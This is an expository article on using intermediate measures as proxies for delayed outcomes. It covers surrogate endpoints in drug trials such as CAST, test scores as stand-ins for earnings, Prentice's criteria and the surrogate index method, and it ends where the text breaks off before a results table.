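# Proxy objectives for delayed outcomes: when an observable intermediate state can stand in for an effect that appears only later

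## Delayed outcomes and why optimisers use stand-ins

A proxy objective is a quantity that someone computes from early observations and tries to improve in place of a result that will appear only much later. Doctors who treat AIDS count CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, as a stand-in for mortality. Online platforms track how varied a user's viewing is as a stand-in for how often that user will return over the long run. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) gives both examples and notes that long-term outcomes are slow to move and noisy as well as late. Medical statisticians usually call the early measure a surrogate, and platform engineers call it a proxy metric.

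An optimiser is any process that selects actions by their score, such as a person, an institution, a programme of experiments or a learning algorithm. After the optimiser takes an action, A, an intermediate state, S, can be observed fairly soon. The delayed outcome, Y, is the result that matters, but it can be measured only long after the action, or at prohibitive cost. In symbols, the chain is A → S → Y. X stands for traits fixed before the action, such as a pupil's age or the parents' income.

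Suppose a school system must choose among several tutoring programmes (A) for ten-year-olds. Its leaders want the pupils to do well as adults, which they measure by earnings at thirty (Y), but next summer they will have only end-of-year test scores (S). Real school systems have faced a similar choice. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, almost 100 studies before the pandemic pointed to impressive gains in maths or reading from frequent tutoring, which sometimes cost more than $4,000 a pupil each year. The trials compared test scores, and based on those results the Biden administration urged schools to spend pandemic recovery money on intensive tutoring.

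### The price of waiting

If a school system judges a tutoring programme for ten-year-olds by their earnings at thirty, it must wait twenty years for the first results. If it tutors 1,000 pupils in each year group at $4,000 each, it will have spent $80 million by then. If the programme turns out to be useless, 20,000 children will also have lost the hours they spent on it. Yearly scores would have given the system's leaders nearly twenty chances to change course. By the time the earnings figures arrive, the tutors and curriculum they relate to will probably be long gone.

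In medicine, waiting for the delayed outcome also raises ethical problems. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group of the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, explains that surrogates show an effect sooner and often with far fewer patients. Where no effective treatment exists, surrogates let patients get a new one earlier. Where good drugs already exist, as for high blood pressure, it would be unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo and count strokes.

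Using a surrogate does not always save much time. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, estimated that establishing whether a cancer drug lengthens life takes about 11 months more than relying on a surrogate, adding roughly 12% to the development cycle. A regulator might accept that delay in exchange for certainty, but it would be too long for a patient with a year to live.

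Online platforms face this problem at the largest scale. They test changes with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts from three days to three months, but the companies care about quarterly or annual business results. In the workshop's standard case, engineers change a ranking algorithm, see seven days of clicks, likes and return visits, and want to know how many people will use the service daily in six months.

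Platforms don't just wait for the delayed outcome because too many experiments would be running at once. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year for two weeks each has about 385 under way at any moment. If each lasted six months, it would have 5,000, all drawing on the same users. At least seven platforms do run some single-feature experiments for three months or more, but these are exceptions, and they carry engineering costs and keep a better version from some users.

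### Speed and precision against bias

An early measure also tends to be more precise, and Project STAR lets us see by how much. This experiment randomly assigned 11,571 Tennessee children to small or regular classes between 1985 and 1989. *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2010) linked the children to their later tax records. Each extra percentile on the kindergarten test was associated with $94 more in annual earnings at age 27, after adjusting for differences between parents.

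Suppose that tutoring raises scores by 5 percentiles and that each percentile adds $94 to annual earnings, for a total of $470 a year. A trial with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the effect. If earnings have a standard deviation of $16,000, a trial that measures earnings needs about 18,000 pupils per group. A trial that measures scores, which have a standard deviation of about 29 percentiles, needs about 520. The same problem arose in STAR, where small classes raised test scores but the estimate of their effect on earnings was too imprecise to show whether there was one.

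The small trial's result depends entirely on the $94 figure. A percentile gained through tutoring may be worth less to an employer than a percentile that a child had anyway, and a figure from Tennessee in the 1980s may not hold elsewhere. If so, the trial gives a precise but wrong answer. Enrolling more pupils would make the answer more precise without correcting this kind of error, which is called bias. Using an early measure makes a trial faster and more precise but risks bias.

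An early outcome can sometimes stand in well for a later one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a California job-training experiment. They found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller, about the same reduction as more than doubling the sample size. But they could check the estimate only because nine years of results were already available. Practitioners at the platform workshop warned that the narrow error bars on such estimates don't account for bias, and that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can badly damage trust.

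Choosing a different proxy does not remove the trade-off. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that the more readily a candidate proxy responds in a short experiment, the less well it detects changes in the long-term metric.

### Arrows, confounding and randomisation

The arrows in A → S → Y are causal claims. The arrow from A to S means that changing only the programme would change the scores. Leaving out a direct arrow from A to Y assumes that tutoring affects earnings only through whatever the test captures. If tutors also teach children to turn up on time, which the test doesn't measure, and employers pay for that, the diagram should include an arrow from A to Y.

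Two quantities can be correlated even if neither affects the other. Well-off parents buy books, which raise scores, and years later they pay for college, which raises earnings. Their children would have high scores and later high pay even if scores had no effect on pay. Statisticians call it confounding when a common cause produces a relation that looks like an effect. In the STAR data, each extra percentile of kindergarten score was associated with $132 of extra earnings before adjusting for parents' characteristics and $94 after, so family background accounted for more than a quarter of the raw relation. Some of the remaining $94 may come from causes that tax records don't capture. Free time can confound platform data in the same way, because it makes people both more active this week and more likely to still be users next year.

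Randomising an action removes confounding. If a lottery decides who gets a tutor, parental income cannot influence the choice, and the two groups differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody recorded. Any difference in average scores larger than chance would produce is the effect of the programme.

But the lottery assigns only A. Researchers can't randomly assign a pupil's score, so within the tutored group the high scorers still differ from the low scorers in family, health and temperament. A flawless tutoring trial therefore gives a sound estimate of the effect on S but leaves the link from S to Y, the source of most of the difficulty with proxies, as confounded as before.

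### Measurements, indicators, mediators and goals

A stand-in for a later outcome is different from a noisy measurement of something that already exists, though the two are easy to confuse. A ten-question quiz measures a child's present reading ability badly, and a hundred questions would measure it better. But no number of questions will measure the child's earnings at thirty, because those do not exist yet. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group distinguishes analytical validation, which establishes whether a test performs well technically, from clinical validation, which establishes whether the thing it measures predicts what happens to patients. Even a test that performs perfectly in the technical sense can fail clinical validation.

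A leading indicator only has to forecast the outcome. A child's postcode may predict adult earnings fairly well, and a government could sensibly use it to plan for future tax revenue, but a school system could not raise earnings by changing the postcodes in its records. The medical equivalent is the prognostic biomarker, which shows how likely a patient is to suffer some event. It is a mistake to use an indicator as a stand-in just because it forecasts well. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* describes a common instance in cancer research. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours do not, and many people conclude from this alone that a drug's success in shrinking tumours can stand in for its effect on survival.

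A mediator lies on the causal path, but it may carry only part of the effect. Suppose programme P raises earnings by $600 a year, $200 through academic skill and $400 through better work habits, while programme Q raises them by $300, all through academic skill. Q would look better on test scores, even though pupils would gain more from P. Athey and colleagues note that research on mediation measures how much of an effect flows through the intermediate variable and how much goes around it, whereas using a surrogate requires assuming that none of it goes around.

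Results from STAR suggest that the example is plausible. The effect of small classes on test scores had faded to statistical insignificance by eighth grade, yet children from those classes were 1.8 percentage points more likely to be in college at age 20, compared with an average of 26.4%. Chetty and colleagues also found that better kindergarten classrooms improved later effort, initiative and behaviour, which are associated with higher earnings even among children with the same test scores. They regard this evidence as only suggestive.

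Finally, an early result may be worth having for its own sake. A child who reads well at eleven has gained something whatever happens at thirty. *Understanding High Schools' Effects on Longer-Term Outcomes* (Mbekeani, Papay and colleagues, 2026) lists several such goals for schooling, including educational attainment, success at work, civic participation, and health and well-being. Drug regulators recognise a similar case in the intermediate clinical endpoint. A heart patient who can exercise for longer is already better off, and that gain can justify full approval if it matters enough to patients. A fall in some blood marker, by contrast, is worth nothing to the patient unless the later benefit follows. The school system therefore has to decide how much it would value higher scores if earnings stayed the same, because only the rest of its case for tutoring depends on the score as a proxy.

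### Four uses of a proxy

Whether a proxy is valid depends on how people use it. According to the FDA-NIH glossary, evidence that is good enough for one use of a biomarker is not necessarily good enough for another. Under American drug law, a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious condition, and the regulator has then required further trials to confirm the benefit. Approval without such trials requires a validated surrogate, which has much stronger evidence behind it.

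The least demanding use of a proxy is to detect whether an action has any effect. The proxy only has to change, in either direction, when the action affects the later outcome, but even this can fail to happen. Mbekeani and colleagues cite a study of Career Academies, American high schools that combine academic and technical courses, which found no measurable effect on test scores but an 11% rise in later earnings. A school system that screened programmes by test scores would have rejected Career Academies.

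A proxy can detect an effect and still get its sign wrong. To get the sign right, it must move in the same direction as the outcome under the particular action being evaluated. A programme that replaces reading for pleasure with test drills will raise test scores, but the pupils may end up worse off. Participants in the platform workshop thought, based on experience more than measurement, that reversals between short-run and long-run effects are rare, and that published work overstates how common they are because they make interesting reading. They named exceptions, including changes to content quality and pricing, and conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce.

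The size of an effect matters as soon as the action costs money. Tutoring at $4,000 a pupil is a poor buy if it adds $50 a year to earnings and an excellent one if it adds $2,000, though both effects are positive. Sigerson and colleagues give two examples in which an effect kept its sign but changed in size. At Pinterest, a test of badges raised daily use by 7% at first and by only 2.5% later on. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A discount that corrected the early Pinterest estimate would make the Pandora one worse. A yes-or-no decision can still be right when the estimated size is well off. This explains how two organisations at the workshop could report that their surrogates led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term results, without any assurance that the estimated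 sizes were right.

The most demanding use of a proxy is to search many actions for the one with the highest score. The search needs only a correct ranking, not correct dollar amounts, but the ranking has to hold for every action the search can reach, including ones nobody had tried when the evidence was collected. That evidence comes from a reference policy, the behaviour under which people observed the relation between proxy and outcome. Optimisation pressure is how far selection on the proxy moves behaviour away from that policy. If a school system chooses among five ordinary tutoring programmes, the one with the best test scores may well be the best. But if there are five hundred, written by companies that know how the system will choose, the winner may be the one that has worked out the format of the test. Its pupils would gain points without gaining the skill that made higher scores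 valuable to employers. A Goodhart effect occurs when selection weakens or reverses the relation between proxy and outcome in this way.

One workshop participant gave an example of this from the platforms and called it "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that brought more people back on day 7 also brought more people back on day 60. A team can raise the day-7 figure by sending every user a notification every seven days. The old relationship with day 60 then no longer applies, because none of the earlier changes worked by reminding people on the day they were counted.

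## Predicting an outcome is not enough to replace it

Suppose a school's motivated pupils score 70 on a test and later earn 40 units a year, while the others score 50 and later earn 20. Each extra point on the test then predicts one extra unit of yearly earnings. The school buys a programme that teaches test tricks, such as eliminating wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and every score rises by 10 points. A forecast based on the earlier relation would have each pupil earning 10 units more a year, but the programme doesn't change anyone's earnings.

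The forecast fails because motivation causes both high scores and high earnings, and the programme doesn't change motivation. More data on the correlation would not have helped, because it was perfect before the programme and is still perfect afterwards, when pupils who score 80 and 60 earn 40 and 20 respectively. But earnings at any given score are now 10 lower. The old line predicts earnings of 30 for a score of 60, while pupils who know the tricks and score 60 earn 20.

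CD4 counts misled AIDS researchers in a similar way. Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, report on 16 major trials. Treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight of them, and CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of those eight. But CD4 counts also improved significantly in six of the eight trials where treatment brought no such benefit. Fleming and DeMets concluded that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. One large trial, Concorde, randomly assigned 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms to take zidovudine at once or to wait for symptoms. Over three years the early group kept higher CD4 counts, but 95 of them died, against 76 in the group that waited. Chance could explain that gap, but early treatment clearly did not bring the survival benefit that doctors had expected from the cell counts.

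### Prentice's definition and criteria

Prentice had already set a stricter standard in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). He reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure S where a test of the hypothesis that A has no effect on S is also a valid test of the hypothesis that A has no effect on Y. He settled for this yes-or-no link because a condition on the size of the effect would be harder to apply. Whether S qualifies also depends on which actions are being compared. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

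To make the definition usable, Prentice derived criteria from it. He stated them for death rates over time, but they are simpler for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. The main criterion is

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

Once S is known, in other words, the action carries no further information about Y. This is the condition called surrogacy, here without the fixed traits X. To see what it achieves, write the chance of the outcome under each action as a sum over the possible values of S:

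P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | S, A) × P(S | A).

Under the main criterion, we can replace P(Y | S, A) with P(Y | S). If the action has no effect on S, we can also replace P(S | A) with P(S). Then A no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the action has no effect on Y either. So any effect on Y must come with an effect on S.

Prentice also required S to predict Y, that is, P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y). Without this requirement, the colour of pupils' exercise books could count as a surrogate for earnings in a trial of a programme that changes only that colour. He excluded actions whose effects on S cancel out, leaving the average risk of Y unchanged.

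The main criterion is very hard to meet. Prentice considered breast cancer screening, where researchers hoped to count advanced cancers instead of deaths. Among women with no advanced cancer, the screened and the unscreened must die of breast cancer at the same rate, so the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough to include almost every dangerous tumour. The two rates must also match among women with an advanced cancer, so the definition has to be narrow enough that screening makes no further difference to them. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

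Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding measures that would qualify. He cited a large prevention trial in which the treated group differed from the controls in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the difference in coronary deaths was apparently smaller than researchers had expected. He suggested that the full benefit of lowering a risk factor may take years to appear, and that lowering it may never make up for past damage.

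### An effect on the proxy without an effect on the outcome

Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, pointed out that the Prentice criterion guarantees an effect on S whenever there is an effect on Y but, contrary to popular belief, does not guarantee the reverse. This is a serious gap because optimising S as a proxy relies on inferring that Y will improve when S does.

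Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, constructed a numerical example. With pupils in place of patients, and steady work as the delayed outcome, it looks like this:

| Score band | Pupils without the programme | Pupils with the programme | Share who later find steady work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 50% |
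| High | 150 | 250 | 80% |

The programme clearly affects scores, leaving 200 fewer pupils in the middle band and 100 more in each of the others. Scores predict steady work, and within each band the programme makes no difference to a pupil's chances of finding it, so the main criterion holds exactly. But 280 of 500 pupils find steady work with or without the programme.

Berger's argument applies to the main criterion on its own, without Prentice's further assumption that this kind of cancelling doesn't occur. Prentice thought the assumption would usually be harmless, but he wanted researchers to justify it from what they knew about how Y depends on S. Cancelling can't happen if S has only two values, such as pass and fail, and exact cancelling must be rare in any case. It is probably more common for a large trial to detect a real change in S that is too small or too brief to matter for Y.

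### Proving that nothing is left over

The main criterion is hard to verify because it states that a difference is zero. Researchers usually fit a statistical model of Y that includes both S and A, and test whether A still predicts Y. If it clearly does, S fails the criterion. If they detect no remaining effect, S may have captured the whole effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect the rest, as a trial with twenty patients would be for almost any S.

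Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating how much of the effect S accounts for. If β is the estimated effect of A on Y, and β_S is the estimate after adjusting for S, the proportion explained is

PE = 1 − β_S / β.

A value of 1 means that nothing is left over, and 0 means that adjusting for S changed nothing.

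They tried this on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. After the first year, 130 men on the drug and 168 on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease. On the model's scale, the drug's effect was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol reduced it to −0.131, so cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, so cholesterol would have passed the simple test. But the 95% confidence interval for the proportion explained ran from 7% to 591%.

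The estimate is so unstable because it divides by β, which the trial measured imprecisely. The drug's estimated effect was only a little over twice its standard error, and Freedman and colleagues concluded that it should be at least four times as large as the error. Even then, if S truly explained the whole effect, a study would have at best about a 92% chance of showing that S explained at least half of it, and a 25% chance of showing that S explained at least three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs objected that researchers who have already measured the effect on Y that precisely have little need for a surrogate. In their example, an eye-disease trial with 190 patients, the interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, it would still have run from 0.22 to 0.75.

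The name is also misleading because, unlike a true proportion, the quantity can be negative or greater than one. In the test-tricks example, pupils who know the tricks earn 10 units less than other pupils would at the same score, so β_S is −10. The programme has no effect on earnings, so β is zero. The formula then divides by zero, which leaves the quantity undefined in the case where a warning is most needed. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 guideline, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Buyse and Molenberghs recommended pooling patient data from several trials, which gives more precise estimates.

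### Principal surrogacy

These methods also have another weakness, which more patients will not fix. Only A is randomized, so the link from S to Y stays confounded, as *Surrogacy assessment using principal stratification and a Gaussian copula model* also warns. Treated and untreated people with the same S may therefore not be comparable.

This can make the main criterion fail even when the mediator carries the whole effect. Suppose that tutoring teaches real skill, that each extra point on the test adds half a unit of earnings, and that motivation directly adds another 10 units. Without tutoring, motivated pupils still score 70 and earn 40, while unmotivated pupils score 50 and earn 20. With tutoring, motivated pupils score 80 and earn 45, while unmotivated pupils score 60 and earn 25. The whole benefit comes through the score, but the line for untutored pupils predicts earnings of 30 at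 a score of 60, because an untutored pupil would need some motivation to reach that score. If the school had recorded motivation among the traits X, the criterion would hold among equally motivated pupils. Methods that combine a surrogate with a second data set rely on this version of the criterion, which conditions on X.

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a rival definition, principal surrogacy. Each pupil has two potential scores, one with the programme and one without it, and two potential levels of earnings. Principal surrogacy groups pupils by their pair of potential scores rather than by the S they actually have. The programme can't change a pupil's pair, so comparing treated with untreated pupils within a group is fair. According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, if S is a good surrogate, the treatment should have little or no effect on Y among people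 whose S it would not change, and some effect among people whose S it would change. Frangakis and Rubin call the requirement that Y can change only where S changes "causal necessity".

Researchers can observe the quantities in Prentice's main criterion once Y has arrived, but principal surrogacy depends on pairs of values that nobody ever observes together. If S is a pass or a fail, a tutored pupil who passes might have passed anyway or only because of the tutoring, and the records look the same in both cases. Researchers have to fill the gap with further assumptions. In *Principal Stratification*, Pearl (2011) questioned the conceptual basis of the approach and invited its users to clarify what it contributes to estimating causal effects.

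Causal necessity is also easy to satisfy when an action changes everyone's S. The test-tricks programme satisfies it because it raises every pupil's score. It fails only the other requirement, because the higher scores don't change earnings.

### How a correlate fails

These definitions set a standard for surrogates but don't explain why a promising correlate can fail to meet it. Fleming and DeMets drew four causal diagrams of how that can happen.

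First, S may not be on the path to Y. The disease produces S by one route and Y by another, so the two are correlated, but changing S doesn't help the patient. The test-tricks programme fails in this way, with motivation, rather than a disease, as the common cause.

A disease can also cause harm by several routes, while the treatment blocks only the one through S. Similarly, in the tutoring example, motivated pupils earn more partly because of what they know and partly for other reasons, but tutoring supplies only the knowledge. Ten extra points from tutoring raise earnings by 5 units, whereas the correlation predicts 10.

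The treatment may also work by a route that bypasses S, or S may be too insensitive to register the effect. People may then reject a useful treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of interferon-gamma in children with chronic granulomatous disease, whose immune cells engulf bacteria but can't kill them. The investigators originally planned to measure only whether the drug improved the killing of bacteria, but before the trial began they redesigned it to count serious infections as well. The drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the killing of bacteria.

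In the last diagram, the treatment affects Y through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol. On average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a trial of 202 women with osteoporosis, sodium fluoride raised bone density in the lower spine by 35%. But the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo, and the investigators concluded that the drug had made bones denser but more brittle.

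Fleming and DeMets considered such unintended mechanisms the most plausible explanation in most cases, though they said they could only speculate about particular drugs. These mechanisms are specific to each treatment, so the same proxy can be misleading for one drug and reliable for another. In a Scandinavian trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25%, and total mortality fell by 30%.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

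After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with these arrhythmias had almost four times the usual risk of dying from cardiac complications, and many of these deaths were sudden. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats, and cardiologists expected this to prevent deaths. The US drug regulator approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias, although nobody had tested whether they saved lives. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them.

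A pilot study that began in 1982 compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients, mainly to see whether a drug could suppress the extra beats safely for a year. The study was too small to reveal any effect on deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry for the larger trial that followed.

That larger trial, CAST, enrolled patients with a recent heart attack, a weakened ventricle and an arrhythmia that caused few or no symptoms. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, doctors first gave the drugs openly to find patients in whom at least one drug suppressed the arrhythmia by 80–90%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo and counted deaths and cardiac arrests due to arrhythmia. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown the improvement in S that doctors were relying on.

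The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, after 33 sudden deaths on the drugs and 9 on placebo. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found this especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of arrhythmic death to begin with. The final figures come from Fleming and DeMets, NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) and the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010):

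| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths (average follow-up 10 months) | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Sudden deaths | 43 | 16 |
| Alive one year after randomisation | 90% | 95% |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators continued with moricizine alone and changed the protocol to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. Moricizine also increased the risk of death.

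If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, or if the drugs had blocked only a minor route to death, about as many patients would have died on the drugs as on placebo. More died on the drugs, so the drugs must have had some harmful effect of their own, as in the diagram where a treatment acts by a mechanism separate from the disease. Of the 37 excess deaths, 27 were sudden, so the drugs may have provoked fatal arrhythmias while they suppressed mild ones.

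Read literally, Prentice's definition would not have ruled out the extra beats as a surrogate in this trial. The drugs affected both the beats and survival, so a two-sided test would reject "no effect" for both. But the drugs reduced the beats and worsened survival, and the definition can't exclude such a reversal because it covers only whether an effect exists.

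## Estimating a delayed effect from a surrogate index

A school system that wants to know how tutoring affects earnings at thirty may already have most of the data it needs in two separate datasets. Its tutoring trial records who had a tutor (A) and how each pupil scored the next summer (S), but those pupils are still children. Its old records contain the childhood scores and current earnings (Y) of people who left school long ago, but not who had a tutor. Both datasets include traits such as parental income (X), but neither contains both A and Y for the same person.

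Athey and colleagues worked out how to combine two such samples. The analyst uses the records to fit a regression that predicts earnings at thirty from scores and traits, then applies it to every pupil in the trial. Each pupil's predicted earnings are the surrogate index. The estimated effect on earnings is the difference in the average index between tutored and untutored pupils.

If the regression is linear, the estimated effect is each score gain multiplied by its coefficient, then added up. Suppose that in the records each extra point in maths goes with $60 more in yearly earnings, and each extra point in reading with $30. If tutoring raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect is 4 × 60 + 2 × 30 = $300 a year. The regression also sets the weight given to each subject, which people would otherwise have to choose themselves.

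The same idea works without a regression. For each tutored pupil, the analyst finds an untutored pupil in the trial with a similar background. The analyst then matches each of the two pupils to an adult in the records who had the same background and childhood scores. The difference between the two adults' earnings estimates the effect of tutoring on the tutored pupil's later earnings.

### Three assumptions

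Let G = 1 for people in the trial and G = 0 for people in the records. Y(1) and Y(0) are a pupil's earnings with and without tutoring, S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding scores, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | A ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X and G = 1 | Among trial pupils with the same traits, those who get a tutor would have done no better or worse than the others under the same treatment |
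| Surrogacy | A ⊥ Y, given S, X and G = 1 | Among trial pupils with the same traits and scores, tutored and untutored pupils will have the same range of earnings |
| Comparability | G ⊥ Y, given S and X | Trial pupils will have the same range of earnings as people in the records with the same traits and scores |

Assigning tutors by lottery guarantees that treatment is unconfounded. Surrogacy is Prentice's main criterion, conditioned also on the fixed traits. Athey and colleagues note that earlier work on surrogates assumed comparability without stating it. The method also needs overlap, which means that every combination of scores and traits in the trial must also occur in the records. If tutoring raises some pupils to scores that nobody in the records reached, the regression has to extrapolate for them.

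To see why the assumptions are enough, call the index m(S, X) = E[Y | S, X, G = 0], where E[...] means an average. For pupils with traits X and treatment a:

E[Y(a) | X, G = 1]
= E[Y | A = a, X, G = 1] (unconfounded treatment)
= E[ E[Y | S, A = a, X, G = 1] | A = a, X, G = 1 ] (averaging over scores)
= E[ E[Y | S, X, G = 1] | A = a, X, G = 1 ] (surrogacy)
= E[ m(S, X) | A = a, X, G = 1 ] (comparability)

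The analyst can compute the last line because the records supply m and the trial supplies the scores in each group. The effect on earnings is the result for a = 1 minus the result for a = 0, averaged over traits.

No one can tell from the two samples whether the assumptions are true. Suppose the trial pupils' future earnings were copied from people in the records with the same scores and traits, regardless of who had a tutor. In a randomised trial, all three assumptions would then hold. If every tutored pupil instead earned 10 units more than that, surrogacy would fail and the true effect would be 10 units larger. The school system's data would be the same in both cases because the trial contains no earnings, so collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

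### The size of the bias

How wrong the estimate is depends partly on how well scores predict who had a tutor. Let e be the share of pupils with traits X who get a tutor, and let r be the share among those with traits X and scores S. Athey and colleagues call r the surrogate score. If surrogacy fails but the other assumptions hold,

true effect − index estimate = E[ D × r(1 − r) / (e(1 − e)) ],

where the average runs over the trial. D is the difference in later earnings between tutored and untutored pupils with the same scores and traits, so it measures what the scores leave out.

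Suppose tutors teach punctuality, which adds 2 units to yearly earnings at any given score, and half the pupils have tutors. Then D is 2 and e(1 − e) is 0.25. If scores don't predict who had a tutor, r is 0.5 for everyone, the fraction is 1, and the index misses the full 2 units. If each pupil's score implies a probability of tutoring of either 0.9 or 0.1, r(1 − r) is 0.09, the fraction is 0.36, and the bias is 0.72 units.

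The index captures the other 1.28 units only because comparability still holds in this example, which requires the records to include tutored pupils too. Punctuality raises average earnings by 1.8 units at scores where nine people in ten had tutors, and by 0.2 at the other scores. This difference becomes part of the estimated relationship between scores and earnings, so the index includes part of the benefit of punctuality. But if the programme is new, nobody in the records had it, and the index omits the full 2 units however well the scores predict treatment.

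In that case comparability fails as well. Its failure adds a second bias:

true effect − index estimate = E[ C × (r − e) / (e(1 − e)) ],

where C is how much more trial pupils will earn than people in the records with the same scores and traits. The second factor measures how far a pupil's score shifts the probability that the pupil had a tutor. If tutoring has no effect on scores, r equals e and the mismatch does no harm. A gap that is the same at every score also does no harm, because it raises the predicted earnings of both groups equally. The damage comes from gaps that vary with the score. If a point was worth 1 unit of earnings to people in the records but is worth only half a unit today, a programme that raises scores by 10 points will appear to add 10 units and will really add 5.

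The estimate is therefore less sensitive to failures of surrogacy, and more sensitive to failures of comparability, when the action strongly affects S.

An analyst can also use the formulas to turn a judgement about D into a range for the true effect. If the school's leaders believe that D is between −2 and 2 units, and scores predict tutoring as well as they do in the 0.9-or-0.1 case, the true effect lies within 0.72 of the index estimate, provided that comparability holds. Athey and colleagues show that with no limit on D or on earnings, any effect size is consistent with the data. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar range for effects that vary between kinds of people.

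### Several intermediate states

The index can combine any intermediate states measured in both samples. This helps when an action affects the outcome by several routes. If tutoring improves maths, language and social skills, and employers pay for all three, an index with only the maths score misses the other two routes.

Extra measures also help when each one is noisy. Suppose that tutoring raises a child's real skill by 10 points, and that half the variation in written exam marks comes from skill and half from luck on the day. Regression gives each exam point only half the weight of a point of skill, because high marks in the records are partly luck. Tutoring therefore raises the exam mark by 10 points, but the estimated gain in skill is only 5 points. Adding an equally noisy oral exam with independent luck raises the estimate to 6.7, and a third such exam raises it to 7.5.

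Athey and colleagues argue that using several measures also makes the index harder to game, for instance by teaching to one test or running clickbait ads that raise only clicks. But each added measure makes it harder to find people in the records who match the trial pupils on all of them. Ma and colleagues address this thin overlap by giving less weight to people with few counterparts.

Estimating the effect from the index can be more precise than estimating it from the outcome itself. Earnings at thirty depend on illness, luck and local employers, which add noise to a trial that measures earnings directly. The index leaves out any variation that scores and traits don't predict. If scores and traits account for a quarter of the variance in earnings, the index has half the standard deviation of earnings. With enough records to estimate the regression precisely, the standard error is also halved,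 and a trial needs only a quarter as many pupils for the same precision.

This precision comes from the surrogacy assumption. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers already have everyone's final outcome, also knowing S makes the estimated average effect more precise only if they assume surrogacy. An analyst who makes that assumption treats everything in the outcome that S and X don't explain as noise, and so discards any part of it that the programme caused.

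### The California job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. MDRC, a research organisation, had run a randomised trial of it, and later researchers had followed the participants for nine years (36 quarters). In Riverside, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were in the control group. Over that period, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

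Athey and colleagues then kept the Riverside treatment assignments but hid the long-term results. They took the records from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and hid which of them had been in the programme. The match was far from ideal. Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training, and the participants differed in ethnicity and work history.

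The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which is the programme's average effect on employment so far. The last column shows the programme effect that remains after adjusting for S and X. This surrogacy test was possible only because the researchers had the long-term results. Standard errors are in brackets.

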